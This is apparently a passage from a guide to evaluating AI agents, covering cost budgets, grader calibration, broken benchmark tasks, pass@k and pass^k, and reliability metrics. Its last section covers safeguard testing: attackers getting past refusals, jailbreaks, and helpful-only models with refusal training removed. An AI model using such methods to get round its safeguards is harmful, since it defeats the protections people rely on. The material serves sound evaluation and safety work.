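A more common mistake is to average over different tasks. Suppose an agent runs once on each of 20 tasks and solves one. The success rate is 5%, and the formula again gives $1,000. But the agent may solve that one task every time, at $50 a success, and never solve the other 19, however much anyone spends. The evaluator has to run each task several times to find out whether the success rate is 5% on every task or varies between them.

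### One model on 68 open problems

Results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show how much this averaging can hide. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a test of unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that he considered difficult and important. An agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof.

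Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 or 72 hours of working time, whichever came first. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. Four other models solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

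| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the solutions to the last three problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the original limit. The setup and the number of attempts also changed, so the extra spending may not be the only reason these problems were solved.

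The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. That total works out to nearly $16,000 for each of the 14 successful attempts, but this average isn't representative of any of the problems. Astra solved problem 74 every time for less than $300, while 172 attempts at the other 63 problems produced no solutions.

Epoch AI excludes the extra attempts from Astra's score, which remains 3%. This is right because the other four models didn't get the same extra spending. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) criticise announcements of AI breakthroughs in mathematics that omit the failures and the cost, calling the solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Epoch AI avoids that problem by publishing both sets of results with their costs, which also shows readers what a larger budget can achieve.

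The 3% is also weak evidence of what AI can do without that limit. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released.

### When the limit is part of the product

A shop might limit how many turns its refund agent takes because a customer who has to answer 14 questions may give up, even if the agent would eventually have sent the money. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test therefore includes a ten-turn limit as one of the conditions for success. The sketch also tracks tokens and latency, which covers how soon the reply starts, how fast the text appears and when it finishes.

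Suppose a new version of the agent resolves 97% of refunds instead of 95%, but takes an average of 14 turns instead of six. That is a small improvement in a test of what the model can do, but a serious decline for the shop. A test with the ten-turn limit would reveal the decline.

Making an agent faster can also make it use more tokens. Anthropic explains that a browser agent can read a page's underlying code, which is fast but uses many tokens, or look at screenshots, which is slower but uses fewer. It found that reading the code worked better for summarising a Wikipedia article, while screenshots worked better for finding a laptop case on Amazon. A team that tracked only tokens might have its agent use screenshots for every task and make it needlessly slow.

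The shop can enforce its limit without stopping the run. It could let each trial continue to 20 turns, count any that takes more than ten as a failure, and record the turn on which each one finishes. If many finish on turn 11 or 12, the agent mainly needs to ask fewer questions. If many still haven't finished by turn 20, the agent probably has a more basic problem.

The same method works for tokens and money. An evaluator who records how much each run had used when it succeeded can calculate the score at any smaller budget without rerunning the test. The calculation is less reliable if the agent is shown its remaining budget, as in Epoch AI's test, because it may then work differently when little is left.

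### Comparing models that differ in price and speed

Giving two models the same budget can favour either one, depending on whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars. Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens and needs 2 million to finish a task, while model B costs $2 per million and needs 6 million. Only A can finish within a limit of 4 million tokens. If the limit is $15 instead, B finishes for $12, but A would need $20.

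McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide shared range, and their study matches tokens. Matching tokens suits research on how models improve, since token counts don't change when a developer cuts its prices. But tokens are an imperfect unit, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Budgets set in money are more useful to buyers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that teams defending computer systems learn more from an agent's performance at a cost limit than from its peak ability.

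A money limit makes a model's score depend on its prices. Epoch AI calculates each model's costs from its developer's standard prices and recalculates them later if those prices weren't public during the test. If Astra's prices had been 25% higher, its $247 solution would have cost $309, and the same model's score would have fallen from two problems to one.

Time limits also affect models unequally. Astra spent about $15 an hour on the problems it solved, so it would reach $300 after roughly 20 hours. A model that spent less than about $4 an hour would run out of time before spending that much. A slow service could lower that model's score but would be much less likely to affect Astra's.

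A shared limit can also hide differences between models if it is too low. UK AISI estimated the time horizons of frontier models on its hacking tasks, defined here as the length of task they complete 80% of the time. At the current frontier, the estimate is about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

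UK AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its regular series of time horizons because, it says, success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. The larger budget is therefore better for judging how dangerous a current model is.

### What an evaluator with little money can claim

Large budgets are sometimes affordable. At UK AISI's average of $10 a run, 20 hacking tasks with five runs each would cost about $1,000. But Epoch AI's test costs up to $20,400 for one model, which many small organisations can't afford.

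The Network advises evaluators to start with small runs on part of the data to find bugs before paying for the full test. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and what evaluators should prioritise when they can't afford everything. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

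Until such methods exist, a low-budget evaluator can report which tasks a model solved, or that one model beat another at $10 a task, as long as the report states the limit. The evaluator can't claim that a model is unable to do the tasks it failed.

A small sample of longer runs can show how much the low limit reduces the score. Suppose an evaluator has $2,000 and spends half of it on 100 tasks at $10 each, of which the agent solves 30. It then picks ten of the 70 unfinished runs at random and continues each with another $100. If three succeed, about 21 of the 70 might have succeeded with the extra money, which would raise the score to about 51%. Because only ten runs were continued, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 35% to 76%, but the result is still good evidence that the agent would score above 30% at the higher budget.

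## Grading results and repeating runs

Graders can badly misjudge whether an agent succeeded. On CORE-Bench, correcting the grading alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17 points. Even with accurate grading, an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore have to test their graders and run each task more than once.

### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever it can settle the question, with a model where code can't, and with people mainly to check the automated graders. In the refund test, the work might divide like this:

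| Grader | What it can check | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the database shows one refund of the right amount; whether the agent called the identity tool; how many turns it took | Almost nothing per run, once somebody has written the check | Rejects a valid answer in an unexpected form, or accepts a wrong one that fits the pattern |
| Model | Whether the explanation was clear, the tone suitable and the claims consistent with the returns policy | One or more model calls per run | Gives different verdicts on the same transcript; favours long answers |
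| Person | All of these, and whether the grading rules make sense | Expert time, and days of waiting | Reviewers disagree, get tired and can read only a small share of the runs |

If a customer's kettle is eligible for a refund and a code grader checks the agent's reply by searching for the word "eligible", it will reject "you qualify for a refund" and accept "your kettle is not eligible". Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) include both mistakes in a checklist for benchmark designers in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They also warn about replies that pass by listing every possible answer.

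Research reports are harder to grade because experts may disagree about whether a report is complete. Anthropic suggests checking separately whether the retrieved sources support each claim, whether the report includes the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative or just the first ones the agent found.

A task with several graders also needs a rule for combining their results. The evaluator can require a pass from every grader, or give each one a weight and set a pass mark. With weights, an agent can pass without meeting an essential condition. If the refund counts for 40% and the identity check, the confirmation and the tone for 20% each, an agent that does everything except check the customer's identity scores 80%, and passes if the pass mark is 80%. The identity check should be compulsory whatever the weights.

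Anthropic also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and a team improving the agent needs to see the difference. But the customer still hasn't received the refund, so a report should also give the share of trials that succeeded completely.

### Calibrating a model grader

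A model grader reads a transcript and applies a written rubric. To calibrate the grader, people grade a sample of the same transcripts, ideally without seeing the model's grades, and the evaluator compares the two sets of grades. Some disagreements will reveal vague wording in the rubric, and others a rule that the people applied but the rubric left out. The evaluator revises the rubric and repeats the comparison on new transcripts. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once the model's grades closely match the human ones.

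OpenAI's developer guide reports that strong model graders can agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. But a poor grader can also have a high rate of agreement. Suppose people read 100 refund conversations and find the explanation clear in 80. The model grader passes 76 of those 80 but also passes 10 of the 20 unclear ones. It agrees with people on 86 conversations, while a grader that passed everything would agree on 80.

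This grader passes half of the unclear explanations, so its score would understate a decline in the agent. If a later version explained itself clearly only half the time, the grader would still pass about 73% of its conversations. The score would fall by less than 14 points when the true decline was 30. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often the grader passes bad work and how often it fails good work.

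**Separate graders.** Anthropic suggests grading each dimension with its own model grader. For the refund test, one grader could judge empathy, another clarity, and a third whether the agent's claims match the returns policy. A single grader might score the agent higher on accuracy because its apology was warm, and an overall score wouldn't show which quality had changed.

Anthropic also suggests telling the grader to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. For example, if the transcript leaves out the result of the order lookup, the grader can't tell whether the refund was the right amount. Without this option, it may invent a reason for a verdict. A person can then grade the cases marked "Unknown". Dropping these cases instead would distort the score if they come mostly from the hardest conversations.

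Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), software for building and testing agents, runs each model grader several times and takes the majority verdict, according to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*. If a grader is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right about 94% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct an error the grader makes every time, such as misreading the returns policy, and it makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

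OpenAI's guide warns that model graders tend to prefer longer answers and that the order of two answers can affect which one they choose. It recommends pass/fail judgements or comparisons between two answers, with the grader reasoning before it decides. An evaluator can check for the order effect by swapping the answers and grading them again.

The calibration sample should include bad answers that a real agent rarely gives, because a sample of only sensible replies can miss grading errors. In WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, some tasks have the correct answer "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the model grader marked empty replies to them as correct.

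### Grading the outcome or the path

Anthropic advises against requiring an agent to make particular tool calls in a fixed order. In its experience, agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee, so this requirement marks valid solutions as failures. It prefers to grade what the agent produced.

Google's documentation is more favourable to grading the path. ADK has a score that compares the agent's tool calls with an expected list, and Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes a similar exact-match metric. The ADK documentation recommends its score for regression tests, for workflows that require a set order, and for tasks where a small deviation could change the result. The score has three levels of strictness. *Exact*, the default, allows no missing, extra or reordered calls. *In order* requires the expected calls in sequence but allows others in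 between. *Any order* requires only that all the expected calls appear. An older version of Google's documentation described only exact matching.

OpenAI's developer guide falls between the two. It suggests testing whether the agent chose the right tool, gave it the right input and handed work to the right agent. In one of its examples, the agent should ask why the customer wants to return an item before it processes the return. The guide doesn't describe matching a whole run against a fixed sequence.

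The refund test shows what each of ADK's options would accept. Suppose the expected list is to verify the customer's identity, look up the order, pay the refund and send a confirmation, and the agent makes all its calls in response to one message:

| What the agent did | Exact | In order | Any order | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify, look up, refund, confirm | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
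| Verify, look up, read the policy, refund, confirm | Fail | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Look up, verify, refund, confirm | Fail | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| Look up, refund, verify, confirm | Fail | Fail | Pass | No |

None of the options gives the correct verdict on all four runs, because the list includes steps whose order doesn't matter. If the evaluator shortens the list to "verify, refund" and uses in-order matching, all four verdicts are correct. In-order matching would still accept an agent that verified the customer and then refunded her twice, so the evaluator also has to check the database.

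A pass mark below 1.0 can also let an important error through. Google's tutorial *Evaluating Agents with ADK* sets a threshold of 0.8 on the tool-call score for a customer service agent. ADK scores each turn of a conversation as one or zero and averages the scores, so a five-turn conversation can pass with one wrong turn, even if that is the turn in which the agent should have checked the customer's identity. The ADK documentation recommends a threshold of 1.0 when every turn has to match.

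Skipping an identity check is an error even when the outcome is correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but never verifies the caller, because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but someone who guessed a reference could change a stranger's flight the same way.

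Anthropic's position allows for cases like this. Its sketch of a refund test requires a call to the identity tool, though it doesn't specify when. So in practice the two companies disagree mostly about defaults. Google starts with an exact sequence that the evaluator can relax, while Anthropic starts with the outcome and adds the few steps that matter. Anthropic's default is safer for most tests, because an evaluator who forgets to relax an exact match will fail agents for taking different steps.

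Evaluators can also check some rules about the steps an agent takes by testing the outcome. For example, if a few simulated customers give somebody else's order number, an agent that skips the identity check will pay the wrong person, and the database will record the payment. This works only for the tricks that evaluators thought to include.

### Broken tasks and reference solutions

A task is broken if nobody can solve it as written, or if its grader rejects correct solutions. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench that found a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. An agent that saved a correct script elsewhere would fail.

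METR's time-horizon suite had a similar problem. Several tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Anthropic, whose models were among those that lost marks, reports that models that ignored the stated goal did better than those that followed it. The error therefore affected comparisons between models as well as individual scores.

Anthropic recommends writing each task so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on any attempt, and stating in the task everything the grader will check. It also recommends creating a *reference solution*, a known answer that passes every grader, to show that the task is solvable and that the graders can recognise at least one correct answer.

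Anthropic says that if a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is most likely broken. That makes sense for product tests, but it doesn't apply to every benchmark. GPT-6 Astra made 172 failed attempts on 63 of Epoch AI's Erdős problems, but this doesn't suggest that the problems are broken, because no mathematician had solved them when the test was designed.

A reference solution also won't show whether the grader rejects other correct answers. Every problem in SWE-bench Verified comes with a human-written fix, but the tests come from the same code change as the fix and may depend on its details. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so an agent that fixes the bug with a different function fails. A second solution, written by someone who has seen only the task description, would expose this kind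 of mistake.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI has audited both benchmarks, which test whether agents can make changes to real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the first audit, and its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the second.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
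|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 tasks | 731 public tasks |
| Tasks that OpenAI examined closely | 138 that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents with a researcher making the final judgement; separately, five engineers per task |
| Broken tasks | 82, or 59% of those examined and 16% of the benchmark | 200 according to the agent review and 249 according to the engineers, or 27% and 34% of the benchmark |
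| OpenAI's decision | Stopped reporting scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro | Withdrew that recommendation |

In 49 of the 82 broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the tests required specific implementation details, like the function name above. In another 26, they checked for features that the task description had left out. For example, one code change fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

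OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, if 82 of the 500 tasks are unfair, an agent that never guesses a hidden requirement can score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the room for improvement was in tasks that agents could pass only by luck or by already knowing the answer.

When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones, but these flaws still got through. A reviewer reading a test can easily overlook an assumption that becomes obvious after several correct solutions have failed it. OpenAI's second audit used models' failed attempts to find suspicious tasks, which is probably the better starting point.

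The SWE-bench Pro audit also found that some tests checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review found it in 4.1%.

Such tasks may help explain how a model reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 of its 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, either because the tests were too weak or because it met a requirement the task didn't state. Removing the broken tasks could raise or lower its score, so readers can't just add a few points to allow for unfair tests.

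### Benchmarks that reward doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues set two requirements for a sound benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade shows that the agent succeeded. They drew up a checklist after studying 17 widely used agent benchmarks, then applied it to ten of them. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

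| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible requests, the grader checks only that the database hasn't changed | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
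| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | For one type of attack, the grader looks for a command in the database log, whether or not it ran | 32.5 points too high |

These results date from July 2025, and the benchmarks' maintainers may have fixed some of the flaws since. The most striking result is from τ-bench, where an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, three points less than the agent that did nothing. Without that comparison, a reader would have thought GPT-4o could handle about a third of the requests.

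Outcome grading is weakest on tasks where the right result is no change. If a customer asks for a refund six months after the deadline, an agent that refuses leaves the database in the same state as one that crashes. The evaluator also has to check, for example, whether the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it was refusing.

Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to test any task suite. The agent should fail every task that the reference solution passes, and the reference solution should pass them all. If the agent passes some tasks, the evaluator can repair those tasks or publish the agent's score as a baseline.

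### pass@k and pass^k

An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials could be excellent or useless, depending on whether the user can try again. Two measures capture the difference. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each trial, the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. With ten trials, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is below 6%.

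A programmer who can run the tests and keep whichever of three solutions works would care about the 98%. A shop whose customers each get one conversation with the refund agent would care more about the 42%, because it is the chance that three similar customers all get the right result. Anthropic recommends choosing the measure based on what the product needs.

These formulas apply to one task at a time. Suppose one agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task, while another always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 75%, but the first has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%, while the second scores 75% on both. Putting the average success rate into the formulas would give the second agent the first agent's scores, so an evaluator has to calculate the scores for each task before averaging them.

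Estimating pass^k also takes more trials than it might seem. If an agent succeeds in three of five trials, cubing 0.6 gives a pass^3 of about 22%. But only one of the ten ways to pick three of those five trials contains three successes, so a fairer estimate is 10%. Cubing the observed success rate overstates consistency on average because lucky results raise the cube by more than equally unlucky results lower it.

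METR's 2024 protocol measured dangerous abilities by average success rather than pass@k, even though an attacker can keep trying. METR argued that its tasks were mostly routine steps that an agent would have to do reliably, and that a model that succeeds at each step 10% of the time is extremely unlikely to complete a plan with dozens of them. A rule based on a single success is also very noisy, which gives a developer more scope to rerun the test until it gets the result it wants. METR's argument is weaker for tasks such as finding one serious software flaw, where a single success may be all an attacker needs.

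### How many runs are enough

METR found that an agent's results could vary widely between runs, even with the same prompt and a "temperature" of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Evaluators therefore need to repeat runs, and the number of runs depends on how close the score is to any threshold that matters. METR also advises against using a temperature of zero because it seemed to reduce performance.

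METR lets developers repeat the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval is below the threshold, but it requires a correction for stopping early. Without one, each extra round adds another chance of getting a favourable result by luck. If the model's true score is exactly at the threshold, the interval has about a 2.5% chance of being entirely below it after one round. If the evaluator checks after each of five equal rounds and stops at the first favourable result, the chance rises to about 7%.

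METR doesn't specify which correction to use. A simple, cautious choice is to fix the number of checks and use a wider interval at each. With five checks, a 99% interval each time keeps the overall error rate within that of a single 95% interval. The evaluator has to commit to this before seeing any results, because someone who plans one round and then adds four more has already made the first check without the correction.

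More runs don't help if the main uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If an agent always solves 25 of 50 tasks and always fails the other 25, ten runs of each task still give 50%, but another 50 tasks of the same kind might have given 40% or 60%. The 95% interval for the agent's success rate on such tasks is roughly 36% to 64%. An evaluator who treated the 500 runs as independent would report 46% to 54%, which is far too narrow.

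Families of similar tasks cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If six tasks differ only in the product the customer is returning, solving all six is little more impressive than solving one. METR suggests reducing the weight of such tasks, for example by making a family's total weight grow with the logarithm of its size.

### METR's 2024 score, worked once

METR's 2024 protocol converted success rates into a task length using a calculation simple enough to do by hand. METR now fits a curve to each agent's results instead, so the older score is mainly of historical interest.

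The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers one to four minutes, and each level after that covers tasks four times as long. The evaluator averages the runs of each task, then averages the tasks in each level. One of METR's example agents has these success rates:

| Level | Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 |
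| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.10 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 |

The sum of the rates is L = 3.34, and the horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60 = 4^3.34 / 60 ≈ 1.7.

For example, an agent that always succeeds on the first three levels and never on the others has an L of 3. Its score is 4³, or 64 minutes, which is almost exactly where the third level ends. A real agent fails some easier tasks and solves some harder ones, and its score is the task length at which those failures and successes balance. Each level counts equally, so adding 50 easy tasks to level 0 doesn't raise the score, although it would raise a plain percentage.

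The method is weakest at the top of the scale, because METR had only one or two tasks in each of the last two levels. If level 5 had two tasks and the example agent always solved one of them, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. Another of METR's example agents succeeds on 70% of tasks that take several minutes and 20% of those that take a month, which gives a horizon of 2.8 hours. METR would treat that score as misleading, because an agent that can do a month's work should rarely fail at ten minutes' work.

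### Measuring reliability separately

A company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know more than its success rate. Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 metrics in four groups, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Group | What it measures | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Ran every task five times |
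| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and rephrased requests | Triggered faults in 20% of tool calls, altered the formats, and wrote five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | Used a language model to find violations in the transcripts |

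The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a general test of web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench's airline set. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, while one that it passes in three runs out of five scores 0.04. An agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

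Accuracy rose substantially from the oldest models to the newest, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when tools failed, but several did worse when a request was rephrased.

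Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA their confidence ratings were no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. If an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, its average confidence is exactly right, but its ratings don't help a person decide which answers to check.

When a model improves from no successes in five runs of a task to three, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from tasks that models have only begun to solve. Inconsistency on those tasks is still a problem for anyone who depends on them, but it isn't evidence that the models have become more erratic at work they could already do.

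The good results on failing tools may also be inflated. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If 20% of calls fail at first, only about 2% of all calls would end in an error that reaches the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02). A test with longer outages could show the differences between models more clearly.

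Broken tasks also distort reliability scores. In the researchers' comparison, the agents' confidence ratings looked more accurate on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that fails an impossible task in all five runs is scored as perfectly consistent.

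Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could produce different results. They also respond to the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but point out that today's models fail, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%. On τ-bench, the newest frontier models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

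## Stating whether safeguards are off, on or under test

An agent that refuses to break into a practice server leaves it in the same state as an agent that tries and fails. A grader that checks only the server gives both a zero, although the first agent may have been able to do the task. To interpret the score, readers need to know whether the safeguards were off, on or under test. The developer may have removed them so that the evaluator could measure the model's underlying ability. The evaluator may have left them on to see how the product behaves for ordinary users, or tested them by trying to get past them.

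### One set of tasks under three conditions

Model A, from the earlier example, solves 40 of 100 practice servers with its safeguards off. Suppose the evaluator then turns the safeguards on and repeats the test with the same plain instructions. Finally, a skilled attacker tries to make the safeguarded model cooperate. For simplicity, assume the model can solve the same 40 servers each time.

| | Safeguards off | On, plain instructions | On, skilled attacker |
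|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Tried and failed | 60 | 15 | 58 |
| Solved | 40 | 5 | 32 |

The 5% in the second test understates the model's ability by 35 points, because the 80 refused runs didn't show what the model could do. Leaving those runs out gives five of 20, or 25%, which is still too low because the tasks the model accepted were harder than average. It could have solved 44% of the tasks it refused.

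In a safeguard test, the same 80 refusals count as successes for the safeguards, although only 35 of them prevented an attack that would have worked. That result also covers only people who ask plainly. The skilled attacker succeeds in 32 of the 40 attacks that could work, so the safeguards stop only a fifth of them.

When a company tests its own product, a refusal can be a mistake. If a shop's filter blocks a customer who writes that her kettle "blew up", she doesn't get her refund, and the shop should count the run as a failure.

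### What the guidance asks evaluators to disclose

OpenAI wants reports to state whether the results include refusals and, if so, how many samples were affected. Readers can then work out how far the score could be from the model's real ability. If a model solves five of 100 tasks and refuses 80, its true success rate could be anywhere from 5%, if it would have failed every refused task, to 85%, if it would have solved them all. With only two refusals, the range would be 5% to 7%.

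The Network asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were enabled and to justify that choice based on the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators who tried to bypass the safeguards should also record the methods they used and the effects of those methods. Publishing a working method could help attackers, so it makes sense to give the details to the developer and publish only a general description.

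Developers could also choose the condition that makes a model look safest. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn about developers that publish results only from models with safeguards applied. Such a model can appear less dangerous than it will be if somebody later finds a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards). In their checklist, they ask which safety measures were active during the test and how the evaluator adapted the elicitation.

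METR's 2024 guidelines classify ethical refusals as spurious failures, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. This suits METR's concern about stolen models, because a thief can retrain them. But if the evaluator counted spurious failures as successes, as METR allows, the 80 refusals would raise model A's score to 85%, more than double its real ability. An evaluator who sees this many refusals should remove the cause and rerun the tasks.

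NIST's separate draft on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. Suppose model A scored 40%, 35% and 5% in these three tests. Most of the protection would then come from the product, so the model would have little protection against misuse if a customer built it into different software.

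### Which safeguards are off

"Safeguards off" can describe several setups. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests, filters both requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans accounts for misuse. Switching off the filters would leave the refusal training in place, because that training is part of the model.

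Developers can also remove a model's tendency to refuse by training it further to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls the result a helpful-only model. The extra training might also change the model's abilities. An evaluator can check this by running the original and helpful-only versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as ordinary programming, where neither should refuse. Agents without safeguards need especially careful containment.

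An outside evaluator usually can't make a helpful-only version of a closed model, so it depends on the developer for one. OpenAI reports that outside organisations tested GPT-5's abilities in cybersecurity and biosafety with and without safety mitigations. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also had biology experts try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, and described the exercise in both system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

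OpenAI's post gives the broad condition the testers worked under, but doesn't list the mitigations the company removed for each organisation. "Without safety mitigations" could mean a helpful-only model with no filters, or a normal model with its filters off. A more useful entry for model A would state that the developer had removed the refusal training, turned off both filters and suspended account bans. It would also state that the model refused none of the 100 tasks and that nobody tried a jailbreak.

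The distinction matters less for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain, so the score with safeguards off is also a reasonable estimate of the capability a determined user will have. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harmful uses to estimate the worst case. It asked external assessors to review the method rather than repeat the work, which needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the major developers have.

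### Recognising a refusal

Refusals are harder to count in agent tests than in question-and-answer tests. An agent may scan a server, find a weakness and only decline to go further on its thirtieth turn. It may also write a report on the weakness instead of exploiting it, without saying that it has refused. If a filter blocks a response, the harness may record the block as a technical error and try again.

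The Network suggests searching transcripts for typical refusal phrases and using language models to find less obvious cases, then checking a sample of the results by hand. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss the agent that wrote a report without saying it was refusing. The Network acknowledges that evaluators have no robust way to avoid unintended refusals.

Evaluators also disagree about what a refusal is. Suppose somebody asks a model to break into a server, and it declines but explains how to protect one. *BioTIER* and a study of dishonest model answers would label this response differently:

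| | Rule | Label for this response |
|---|---|---|
| *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how often models refuse dangerous biology questions | General or related information in place of what the user asked for is a refusal | Refusal |
| *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) | Declining the main request but offering alternatives or general advice is not a refusal | Not a refusal |

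Each rule suits its purpose. *BioTIER* measures whether the user got the dangerous content of an answer. The other study needed to remove complete refusals from its data before testing how well automated judges recognise harmful answers. The researchers had to replace their first refusal judge because it wrongly flagged partial refusals, so even a clear rule needs checking against human labels. A report that gives a count such as "80 refusals" should also state the rule used to count them.

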